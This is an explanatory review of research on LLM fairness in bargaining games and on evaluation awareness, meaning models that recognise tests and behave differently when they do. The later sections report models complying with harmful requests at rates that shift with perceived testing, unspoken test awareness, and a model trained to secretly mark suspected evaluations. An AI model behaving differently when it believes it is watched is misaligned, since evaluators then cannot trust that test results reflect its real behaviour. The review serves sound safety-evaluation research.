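If a model is generous because it recognises a test, hiding the game should lower its offers. But a disguise also changes who the other party is, who owns the money and what counts as normal behaviour. The most detailed evidence from a bargaining game comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper. It turned a dictator game into a currency trade, and several models then gave away much less. It did not measure whether any model recognised a test.

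### The game and the prompts

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and, in only some of the experiments, two Llama 4 models. They left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because outsiders cannot fully reproduce results from them. All ten models are now more than a year old.

Their dictator game, unlike the standard one, lets the recipient accept or reject the offer. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot, and if B rejects it, B gets nothing and A keeps the whole pot.

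Suppose again that Anna is dividing $10, and that Ben would accept $1 three times in ten and $4 nine times in ten. In the ultimatum game, she does better by offering $4 than $1. Under Cook and colleagues' rule, she loses only what Ben accepts, so on average she earns $6.40 by offering $4, $9.70 by offering $1, and the full $10 by offering nothing.

The selfish offer is therefore 0, as in the standard dictator game. But the option to reject makes the prompt look like the ultimatum game, where an offer of 0 is risky. A model that confuses this game with the ultimatum game may offer 0.4 to avoid a rejection that would not reduce its payoff, so a positive offer is weaker evidence of kindness here than in the standard dictator game.

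Cook and colleagues had the model split the pot with the user, play Player A in a game between A and B, or advise Player A. When it was the adviser, they also told it that Player A wanted as many points as possible. In some prompts, they asked it for a reason.

As a check, they ran a version in which B could choose either of the two shares, so a selfish proposer should make them equal. As advisers, the eight models tested on this version offered between 0.49 and 0.60 on average, close to the selfish answer.

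### Offers before any disguise

The table shows average offers in the plain game when the prompt did not ask for a reason, calculated from Cook and colleagues' regressions.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Splitting with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
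| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama 4 Scout and both versions of Mistral Small offered almost nothing as advisers, but about half when they weren't advisers. They may have offered less as advisers because the money belonged to someone else, or because only the adviser prompt included what Player A wanted.

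Some of these averages are offers that the model rarely made. Several models' answers cluster near 0 and near 0.5, so an average of 0.20 may come from a mix of equal splits and refusals to share.

The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers. Cook and colleagues treat this as a sign of consistent preferences, but a model that answers "half" out of habit would produce the same result.

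### How averse to inequality the models appear

Cook and colleagues also fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers. For an offer p out of a pot of 1, they write the proposer's value as

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α penalises the proposer for keeping more than half. Fehr and Schmidt use β for that penalty and α for the penalty for getting less than the other player, so estimates with the same letter can't be compared. Cook and colleagues also allow for randomness by making the probability of an offer proportional to e^(v(p)/λ), so a larger λ makes the choices noisier.

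They report their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, the weight on greed is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3, which always offered 0. For people, they cite a meta-analysis with weights of 0.42 and 0.49, and conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do. They don't say whether the meta-analysis labels the two weights the same way, but swapping them would not change the comparison.

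The comparison may still exaggerate how much the models care about fairness. The eight high weights all exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. As in the standard dictator game, any weight on greed above 0.5 makes half the best offer, so a higher estimate mainly means that a model offers half more often. With Mistral v0.3's estimated weight of 1.8 and λ of 0.34, an offer of 0.5 is about 2.2 times as likely as one of 0.4. With a weight of 0.6 and the same λ, the two offers would be almost equally likely. A model that nearly always offers half will therefore get a very high weight, whether it cares strongly about equality or is repeating a familiar answer.

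### Offers in the disguised games

Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as three everyday or financial decisions, a technique they call prompt masking.

In the currency exchange, the user has brought yen home from Japan and an acquaintance wants to buy them. The user asks what discount to offer. If the acquaintance refuses, the user changes the yen elsewhere for their full value in dollars. In another version, the buyer is the user's best friend.

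In the trader version, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount or close it at the full market price. In the landlord version, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent, but will receive the full rent from someone else if the tenant refuses and leaves.

In one variant of the landlord story, the tenant asks how large a reduction the landlord will probably offer. The model is then predicting an offer rather than making one, so its answer isn't evidence of its own generosity. Even the ordinary landlord version doesn't fully match the payoffs of the undisguised game, because a tenant who refuses the offer has to find a replacement before leaving.

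The three decisions ask the model for advice, so the best comparison is with the plain adviser prompt. The match is imperfect because the disguised prompts don't say that the client wants the highest possible payoff. Leaving this out should make lower offers less likely, so any further fall in offers is more striking.

| Prompt | OLMo 2 | Phi 4 | Phi 4 Reasoning | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | Gemma 3 |
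|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game, adviser | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Landlord | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Currency exchange, acquaintance | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Currency trader | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The trader figures are less certain than the others because Cook and colleagues report a regression on the logarithm of the position's size without stating the base. The table assumes a position of $201,000 and base-ten logarithms, which fit their standard errors better than natural logarithms do. With natural logarithms, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus would offer about 0.43, more than in the plain game.

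The effect is clearest in OLMo 2, whose offers fell from 0.53 to 0.06. The two Phi 4 reasoning models offered less in every disguise. Phi 4 itself gave away as much in the currency exchange as in the plain game, which meant advising the user to sell $100 worth of yen for about $47. That advice is so poor that it may reflect a mistake or a habit of answering "half" rather than generosity. Gemma 3 offered more in the landlord version.

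Cook and colleagues report that both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency exchange and trader versions. Llama 4 Scout offered 0.45 as Player A, but only 0.01 as an adviser in the plain game, where Maverick offered only 0.02 in the same role. The change of role could therefore explain the whole drop.

Some other models' offers fall even without the adviser role. Cook and colleagues also ran a first-person version of the currency exchange, although they don't print its wording. OLMo 2's average offer fell from 0.51 when splitting a pot with the user to 0.15 in this version. Phi 4's fell from 0.54 to 0.37 and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus's from 0.34 to 0.24, while Phi 4 Reasoning's fell only from 0.36 to 0.31.

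The researchers acknowledge that they found their disguises through substantial trial and error. If they kept the versions that lowered offers, a disguise chosen without looking at the results might lower offers less.

### Signs that models remembered the ultimatum game

Several of the models' reasons would make sense in the ultimatum game but not in this one. A selfish player has no reason to care about acceptance here, because they keep everything if the offer is rejected. Yet Phi 4 explained its offer of 0.4 by citing "insights in game theory where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3, which offered little or nothing, wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing."

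When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to think like Kathleen, an accountant, it correctly restated the unusual rule that it would keep the entire pot after a rejection. It still recommended giving 45 per cent, partly because this "ensures that both parties have an incentive to accept the offer".

The simplest explanation is that all three models drew on what they had learned about the ultimatum game. Phi 4 used the offers that people usually accept, while Gemma 3 used the textbook argument that a rational responder will accept any offer. Recognising the game can therefore push an offer towards half or zero, depending on which of these the model uses.

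A kind proposer might also want the other player to accept, since the other player gets money only by accepting. This could explain Kathleen's answer but not Gemma 3's. Cook and colleagues quote these answers as illustrations and do not count similar ones. None of the quoted reasons mentions an evaluation, so they are evidence of recognising the game, not of recognising a test.

### Changing offers without a disguise

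Cook and colleagues tried two other ways of changing the offers. They first gave the models 60 fictional personas, with details such as age, education and occupation. Persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 per cent in every other model they tested this way. Gemma 3 offered nothing when it played as itself but made positive offers under many of the personas.

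They also changed the models' internal activations directly. They wrote pairs of prompts about the currency trader that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". Subtracting the activations for the fair prompt from those for the rational one gave a direction, Δ, called a control vector. They then added a multiple of it, s, at each step of the model's computation:

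g′ₖ = fₖ(gₖ₋₁ + s · Δ)

Here gₖ₋₁ is the output of the previous step and fₖ is the next step. Positive values of s moved offers towards 0 and negative values moved them towards half. The effect was small in the trader version, where offers were already low, but considerable in the plain dictator game. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits.

A vector learned from currency trading therefore also affects how the models divide a pot. This suggests that they represent the choice between fairness and self-interest similarly in both settings. But the paired prompts explicitly told the model to be rational or fair, so the vector may mostly capture that instruction. The result does not show that the trading disguise lowered offers through the same mechanism, or that it made the models less aware of a test.

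### Why a disguise might lower offers

Cook and colleagues write that they do not try to separate a model's knowledge from its preferences. Turning a game into a trade changes at least five things at once that could each lower the offer.

The model may be less likely to recognise a test, because a question about selling yen looks like a request for help. But the trader prompt still looks artificial, because no sensible trader would offer a discount on a position they can close at full price. A model might treat the prompt as a trick question in a finance exam, with 0 as the correct answer. It would then be just as likely to recognise a test, but would identify a different purpose for it.

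A model may also be less likely to recognise a disguised game, and so less likely to recall that people offer 40 or 50 per cent. Cook and colleagues partly favour this explanation. They say the models' reasoning suggests the disguise draws the models away from the academic literature, but they give no figures.

Another experiment by Cook and colleagues shows that disguises can matter even when fairness is not involved. In a job search, the model decides whether to accept a wage or wait for a better one. Many models immediately recognised this as a standard problem in economics, named after John McCall. From the models' decisions, the researchers estimated a discount factor, the value of income in the next period relative to income now. In the plain job search, it was 0.46 higher for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.52 lower for OLMo 2 than when the same problem concerned a financial asset. No other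 person's payoff is at stake, so a wish to look fair can't explain these differences. Knowledge of the problem could explain them, but so could different attitudes to jobs and investments.

Social distance may also matter. People tend to give less to anonymous strangers, and Cook and colleagues designed their disguises to make the other party seem increasingly remote. This could help explain the low offers to an institutional buyer. But social distance explains the currency exchange poorly. An acquaintance is closer to the user than an unnamed Player B, yet three of the five models in the table offered the acquaintance less. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed the average discount by at most about 0.02 in any of them.

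Market norms explain the landlord results better. In the plain game, the five models' average offers ranged from 0 to 0.53, but as advisers to the landlord they all recommended a reduction of between 13 and 26 per cent. Gemma 3's offer rose and the other four fell, as one would expect if the models shared an idea of a plausible rent reduction. The difference in ownership also supports this explanation. The plain prompt describes a pot that the players must divide, while the seller in a trade already owns the yen. A person could share a windfall equally and still see no reason to sell their own property at half price.

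Finally, a model that advises a client may act as if it had a duty to protect the client's money. This could explain why some models offered almost nothing as advisers in the plain game. It can't explain OLMo 2's results on its own, since that model advised Player A to give away more than half, even when the prompt said that Player A wanted the most points. It protected its client's money only when the game became a trade.

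Only the first of these explanations is about test recognition. Under any of the others, a model could offer less in a trade even if it never suspected a test. Cook and colleagues also mention Gui and Toubia's advice to tell the model openly what an experiment varies, because a model that isn't told may behave inconsistently between conditions. This might make the model's answers more stable, but it would defeat the disguise by revealing that the game is an experiment.

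### What people expect of a model that divides their money

The duty explanation assumes that a model acting for someone should keep as much as possible for that person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether the public agrees. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to judge every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game. Half the participants read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, to encourage them to report shared norms rather than private opinions.

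Participants rated the equal split most appropriate in both cases. They judged eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that left less for the recipient than for the model's client. The largest gap, for giving £4, was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" inappropriate.

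In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged whether it was appropriate to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a model to be neither ungenerous to the recipient nor so generous that it treats its own client unfairly.

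If a model had learned these norms, it would have no reason to offer 0 in a dictator game just because it was acting for someone else. Half would be the most acceptable offer, and only offers above half would betray the client. The near-zero advice from Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout therefore doesn't match what the public expects of a delegate. It is easier to explain as the models following the sentence about maximising points.

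The duty explanation could still hold for the currency exchange. Participants judged how to divide £10 in a game, not whether to discount something the client already owned. They also judged as outsiders, while developers train models largely to satisfy the person asking. Someone who approves of equal splits in general may still be annoyed when an assistant tells them to sell their yen at half price. Niszczota and Antoniou measured human expectations and tested no models, so their results don't show how often models follow these norms.

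### A concealed game in which models kept cooperating

Hiding a game does not always make models look more selfish. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, concealed the name of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and called the two actions Blue and Yellow. Each player earned 3 points if both chose Blue, the cooperative action, and 1 point if both chose Yellow. If only one chose Yellow, that player earned 4 points and the other earned 0.

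Five small open models each played 100 rounds, either against a fixed partner or after being told that their partner would keep changing. In earlier experiments, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma and Falcon did so more than 87 per cent of the time. Llama also cooperated more than people did. Phi cooperated less than people did with fixed partners, at 28 per cent, but more with changing ones, at 50 per cent.

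These results weaken the idea that concealing a game's name is enough to remove behaviour that looks generous. But Gao and Raffo did not run a version that named the game, so the results can't rule out that concealment had some effect. Their prompt also described "a repeated two-option game for points" and listed all the payoffs, so a model could still recognise the prisoner's dilemma, an experiment or both. Cooperating with a fixed partner also differs from giving money to someone who can't respond, because it can be profitable if it encourages the partner to cooperate in later rounds.

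The cooperation may not be deliberate. Blue was always the cooperative action and the first one listed, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have looked highly cooperative. This is a real risk, because the order of the actions strongly affected one of the models that Bin Tareaf tested. Gao and Raffo also appear to have run each condition only once. In the fixed-partner version, the 100 rounds are not independent tests, because each prompt included the history of earlier choices.

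Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, provide the missing comparison between a named game and disguised versions of it. At first, the models were told that the game was a prisoner's dilemma and that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Three larger Llama and Qwen models still cooperated in all 50 rounds of every run when they had to answer without reasoning first. Removing the game's name and changing the scale of the payoffs did not end this cooperation, but it broke down when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

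In these models, the labels on the actions mattered more than the name of the game. By contrast, Gao and Raffo found high cooperation even when the labels were colours. The two teams used different models and prompts, and the order of the options may explain some of the gap. Letting the models reason also mattered. With the game still named, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it reasoned step by step before answering.

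Besides the game's name, a dictator game prompt contains loaded words such as "divide", "share" and "offer". A researcher could remove only the name or replace only these words. Cook and colleagues changed the name, players, goods and verbs together, so any of these changes could have caused the fall in OLMo 2's offers.

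## Whether the belief that it is a test changes behaviour

Disguising the game changes too much at once to isolate how recognising a test affects a model's offer. Researchers have therefore tried to change only the model's belief that it is being tested, by telling it that it is or isn't in a test, adding or deleting that thought in its written reasoning, or altering its internal activations.

Almost all of these experiments come from safety evaluations, which usually measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. No published experiment appears to have compared a model's offers in a dictator or ultimatum game when it is told the game is a test and when it is told it isn't.

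### Why comparing aware and unaware runs is not enough

The easiest method is to compare existing runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it does not. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) did this on safety benchmarks in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, which reused their method, models mentioned a test in about 3 to 6 per cent of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

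Differences between prompts can cause part of such a gap. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect the refusal. The same could happen in bargaining. In an invented example, a model plays 100 bare dictator games, always offers 0.5, and mentions a test in 60 of them. It also negotiates 100 purchases, always offers 0.2, and mentions a test in 10. Suspicion doesn't change the offer in either task, but the average offer is 0.46 in the runs that mention a test and 0.29 in the rest.

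The OLMo study therefore compared runs of the same prompt. The model still refused somewhat more often in runs where it mentioned a test, and this gap tended to widen during the last stage of training, though it fluctuated a lot.

Even with the prompt held constant, something else in the reasoning may produce both the awareness of a test and the behaviour. For example, reasoning that starts with what would be fair may lead both to an offer of half and to a remark that someone may be checking. The model may also choose an offer first and mention the test afterwards.

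Comparing a model's behaviour when its reasoning mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't can be misleading. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report that QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, carried out 16 per cent of harmful requests when its reasoning mentioned a test and 39 per cent when it didn't. They believe the gap arose because the second group of requests was less harmful. When they altered the model so that it reasoned about tests more often, it carried out more of the harmful tasks in another dataset.

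The comparison can also hide a real effect, because a model may suspect a test in runs where it doesn't mention one. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri calculated how likely Kimi K2.5 was, after each sentence of its reasoning, to write "The user might be testing". The prompts came from Fortress, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety. Whether a prompt led to a mention of a test in any run explained 24.9 per cent of the variation in a run's highest probability, but whether that run itself mentioned one explained only 0.4 per cent. For a given prompt, the runs labelled "unaware" therefore reached about the same probability as the others. If the model recognised the test in both groups, comparing them would reveal little about the effect of recognition.

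Claude shows a similar gap between recognising a test and mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

### Telling the model whether it is in a test

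A researcher can state in the prompt that the situation is or isn't a test, but the model may not believe it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that shows when it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models, X100, that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but keep adding the sign.

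The table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt identified the model as an X100 and added a statement about the situation.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

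A plain denial almost eliminated the sign, though it could instead have made the model more suspicious. Telling the model that it was in deployment reduced it much less, perhaps because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a developer can evaluate a model that is already in use.

However, the sign may not always reflect what the model concludes. The model learned a rule about evaluations in training, and the statement "not an evaluation" may just stop it from applying that rule. In two sets of agentic tasks, the sign appeared in at most 6.3 per cent of answers, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model behaved differently, because it measured only belief.

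Removing whatever makes a model suspicious may look less odd than telling it that it is not being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave in a job, deleting instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness of the test even in capable models. But deleting such instructions could also change how a model reasons about everything else, so a change in its bargaining offers would be hard to attribute to awareness of the test.

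The two prompts should also differ only in the statement about a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared GPT-OSS-20B's answers to prompts that resembled evaluations and prompts that resembled ordinary use. The evaluation prompts had headings like those of a marking scheme and asked the model to show its work, while the others asked only for an answer. In a bargaining study, asking the model to show its work could by itself change its offer, just as reasoning before choosing changed one Llama model's choices in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma.

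The closest experiment to a test cue in a fairness game comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Other runs reversed the rule. An unbiased model would give similar estimates either way, but most models' estimates leaned towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

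Telling the models in a note that the task was a model evaluation greatly reduced this bias. They may have inferred that the test was about accuracy and therefore paid less attention to the good cause. The same note could raise offers in a dictator game, which looks like a test of fairness, while it could make a model concede less in a purchase where the client wants the lowest price.

The 2024 study that told models about a third-party observer doesn't settle the question either. An observer could be a colleague or customer rather than an evaluator, so a model could respond to one without thinking it was in a test.

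### Adding or deleting the thought

In *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited models' written reasoning. They tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, on four sets of 500 items, covering harmful requests, situations in which misbehaving would help the model reach a goal, moral dilemmas and political statements.

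To add awareness, the researchers took reasoning that didn't mention a test, inserted a sentence about being evaluated, and let the model continue. In control runs, the inserted sentence was about the model's own thinking rather than evaluation. To remove awareness, they cut the reasoning just before the first mention of a test and had the model continue from there, retrying up to 20 times until it finished without mentioning one. In the control runs for this, they cut the reasoning just after that mention.

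They measured the effect with Cohen's ω, which compares how often each answer occurs with and without awareness. In its usual form,

ω = √ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answer i with awareness and qᵢ is its share without. If a model chooses each of two answers half the time, a shift of five percentage points gives an ω of 0.1, which researchers conventionally call small.

Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning produced an ω of at most 0.06 on any of the four sets, and removing awareness produced an ω of at most 0.12. When Knecht and colleagues sorted unedited runs by whether they mentioned a test, the largest difference was 3.7 percentage points.

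The sentence moved answers about politics 11.3 points towards refusing to take a side when it was placed at the very start of the reasoning (ω = 0.27), but had almost no effect on the same questions when it was placed a third of the way in (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. In a dictator game, a model may choose its offer within a sentence or two, so a thought inserted later could come too late to change it.

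The averages also hide opposite reactions between models. On the political statements, GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that changed became more noncommittal. On harmful requests, only Qwen3-32B changed noticeably.

Deleting the thought may not have made the models unaware of the test. They often wrote it again, and many attempts reached the limit of 20. Donnelly and colleagues also cite evidence that models that have learned how evaluations work may act more safely without mentioning one. A model trained on hundreds of papers about the ultimatum game would still have that knowledge after a researcher deleted the sentence naming the game.

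Other teams report clearer effects. According to Aranguri, the study with Bloom found that sentences about evaluation in Kimi K2.5's reasoning caused it to refuse more often on Fortress. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing evaluation awareness from the reasoning made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common.

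Knecht and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 and found almost no shift on harmful requests. Both results can be right, because the teams used different benchmarks. The models in Knecht and colleagues' study rarely behaved unsafely, so awareness could do little to make them safer. On Fortress, Kimi may have been about as likely to comply as to refuse on more of the requests, so a single sentence could be enough to make it refuse.

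Even an effect at the top of Aranguri and Bloom's range would barely change the overall refusal rate if it occurred only when a model mentioned a test. If models mentioned a test in 6 per cent of runs and the effect in those runs was 18 points, the overall rate would rise by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. The rise would be larger if models often recognised a test without mentioning it and this had the same effect.

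What the model thinks is being tested also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of Qwen3-32B on Fortress, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. These figures come from sorting runs by what the model wrote, so other differences between the runs may explain the gap. Still, they make it less surprising that a general sentence about evaluation has little average effect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, similarly points out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

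A dictator game experiment would therefore need several inserted thoughts. One could be that the user is checking whether the model shares fairly, and another that the user is checking whether it knows the selfish solution. A third could be about the prompt's layout. If offers were higher with the first thought than with the third, and lower with the second, what the model believes the test is for would explain the change better than test recognition alone.

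### Altering the model's internal activations

Abdelnabi and Salem changed awareness by editing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its activations. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one naming a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one, and collected passages in which the model suspected a test. A classifier trained on these passages gave them a direction, m, associated with such suspicion. They then found the 800 rows of weights, w, that pointed most nearly in this direction and changed each to

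w + α · m

The model reasons about tests more often when α is positive and less often when it is negative. On HarmBench, QwQ-32B's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 22.9 per cent of cases before the edit, 54.7 per cent with a positive α and 0 per cent with a negative α.

They then gave three models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University and forging one from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

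| Model | Names in the task | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Made up | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Made up | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Made up | 21% | 15% | 40% |

Increasing awareness of being tested made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qwen3 complied more whether its awareness was increased or reduced, but reducing it had the larger effect and roughly doubled compliance. Since edits in both directions raised Qwen3's compliance, part of the change may come from the edits disrupting the model. Testing an equally large edit in a random direction would help to show how much. On two other sets of harmful requests, the edits did not significantly change compliance.

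The edits that made QwQ more suspicious of an evaluation also made it treat the request as hypothetical more often, in 59 per cent of HarmBench cases instead of 28. QwQ may have forged transcripts to please an examiner or because it treated them as something nobody would use. In a dictator game, these two beliefs could push the offer in opposite directions.

Anthropic got a different result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model it has since replaced. As Hobbhahn describes the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), researchers found that many of the internal features that became more prominent during alignment training were associated with evaluation or with content that seemed fake. When they suppressed some of these features, such as one for fake or suspicious content, Claude mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This fits the view that recognising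 a test improves behaviour, at least in that model.

Researchers can check activation steering on a model they have deliberately trained to behave differently during evaluations. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering its activations towards deployment made the hints less common. Steering can therefore reduce a test-dependent behaviour that researchers have created, but when it changes an ordinary model's offers, it's harder to tell whether those offers depended on recognising a test.

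Steering may also leave much of the awareness in place. The model that marks its belief with § used the sign on 99.7 per cent of exam questions, and steering towards deployment reduced this only to 90.6 per cent, while a written denial reduced it to 0.1 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of detector, and none could reliably predict the sign from the activations. So if steering doesn't change a model's offers, a researcher can't be sure that the model stopped recognising the test.

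### Whether the intervention acts on refusal directly

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. A direction that researchers label "test awareness" may point partly towards refusal. Steering against it would then reduce refusals directly, even if suspecting a test had never influenced them. The objection applies to Abdelnabi and Salem's edits and to system-card experiments such as Anthropic's.

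Feng and colleagues tested this, mainly in QwQ-32B, by changing the activity of individual neurons. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mention a test with its activity elsewhere in the same reasoning, and ranked the neurons by the difference. They then fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Without this change, the models mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced that to at most 1.4 per cent. Fixing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

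QwQ also refused less often, and the missing sentences couldn't explain all of the change. On questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, Feng and colleagues found that holding 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Holding random neurons lowered it to 54.5 per cent.

They then repeated the intervention without changing how strongly the neurons pushed the model towards refusal. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to the output of one layer of the model, and r a direction of length 1 associated with refusal. The adjusted change is

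Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

The adjusted intervention subtracts the part of Δ that lies along the refusal direction r. If the original intervention moves the output 3 units away from refusal and 4 units in a direction unrelated to refusal, the adjusted version keeps only the 4 units. With this adjustment, mentions of a test stayed rare, but some of the refusals came back.

Comparing the two interventions let Feng and colleagues divide the fall in refusals between three possible causes.

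| Possible cause | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons push less strongly towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness weakens, or something else changes inside the model | 39–47% |

The share attributed to the missing text may be zero, given its margin of error. The last share is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, because it also includes the effect of any other internal change.

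Another result supports the objection more directly. When Feng and colleagues used a steering direction like Hua and colleagues', QwQ refused less often on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, but mentioned tests only slightly less. When they instead held 1,000 neurons fixed, mentions of tests fell sharply and refusals hardly changed.

But the neurons' push towards refusal may be more than a side effect. If recognising a test activates a neuron, and that activity makes the model refuse, then awareness affects behaviour through that neuron. If the neuron responds to any talk of rules or danger, it was selected as a "test" neuron partly by accident, and the fall in refusals is weak evidence about the effect of recognising a test. Feng and colleagues show that the same neurons are involved in awareness and refusal, but their division into three shares doesn't show which of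 these is happening.

The results for QwQ also conflict. Abdelnabi and Salem found that making it less aware of being tested reduced its compliance with harmful tasks, while Feng and colleagues found that suppressing this awareness reduced its refusals. The tasks and methods differed, so the results could both be right, but the same model can appear to behave better or worse without awareness depending on how researchers suppress it.

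### When a "test" direction overlaps with a "be fair" direction

The objection also applies to bargaining. A model that suspects a fairness test is likely to write about both tests and fairness, perhaps in the same sentence ("They want to see whether I share equally"). A direction extracted from such passages would probably represent both. If a researcher steered against it and the offer fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the model might have stopped suspecting a test, or the steering might simply have made it less fair.

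The second possibility is realistic because Cook and colleagues changed offers in the dictator game with a control vector derived from prompts about being rational or fair. A researcher could extract a similar fairness direction, f, scale it to length 1, and apply Feng and colleagues' adjustment with f in place of r.

Suppose that removing the whole test direction lowers the offer from 0.5 to 0.2, but removing it while preserving its fairness component lowers the offer only to 0.4. The fairness component would account for 0.2 of the 0.3 fall. Recognising a test may raise offers by making fairness more important to the model, so it would be too hasty to subtract that 0.2 as an error.

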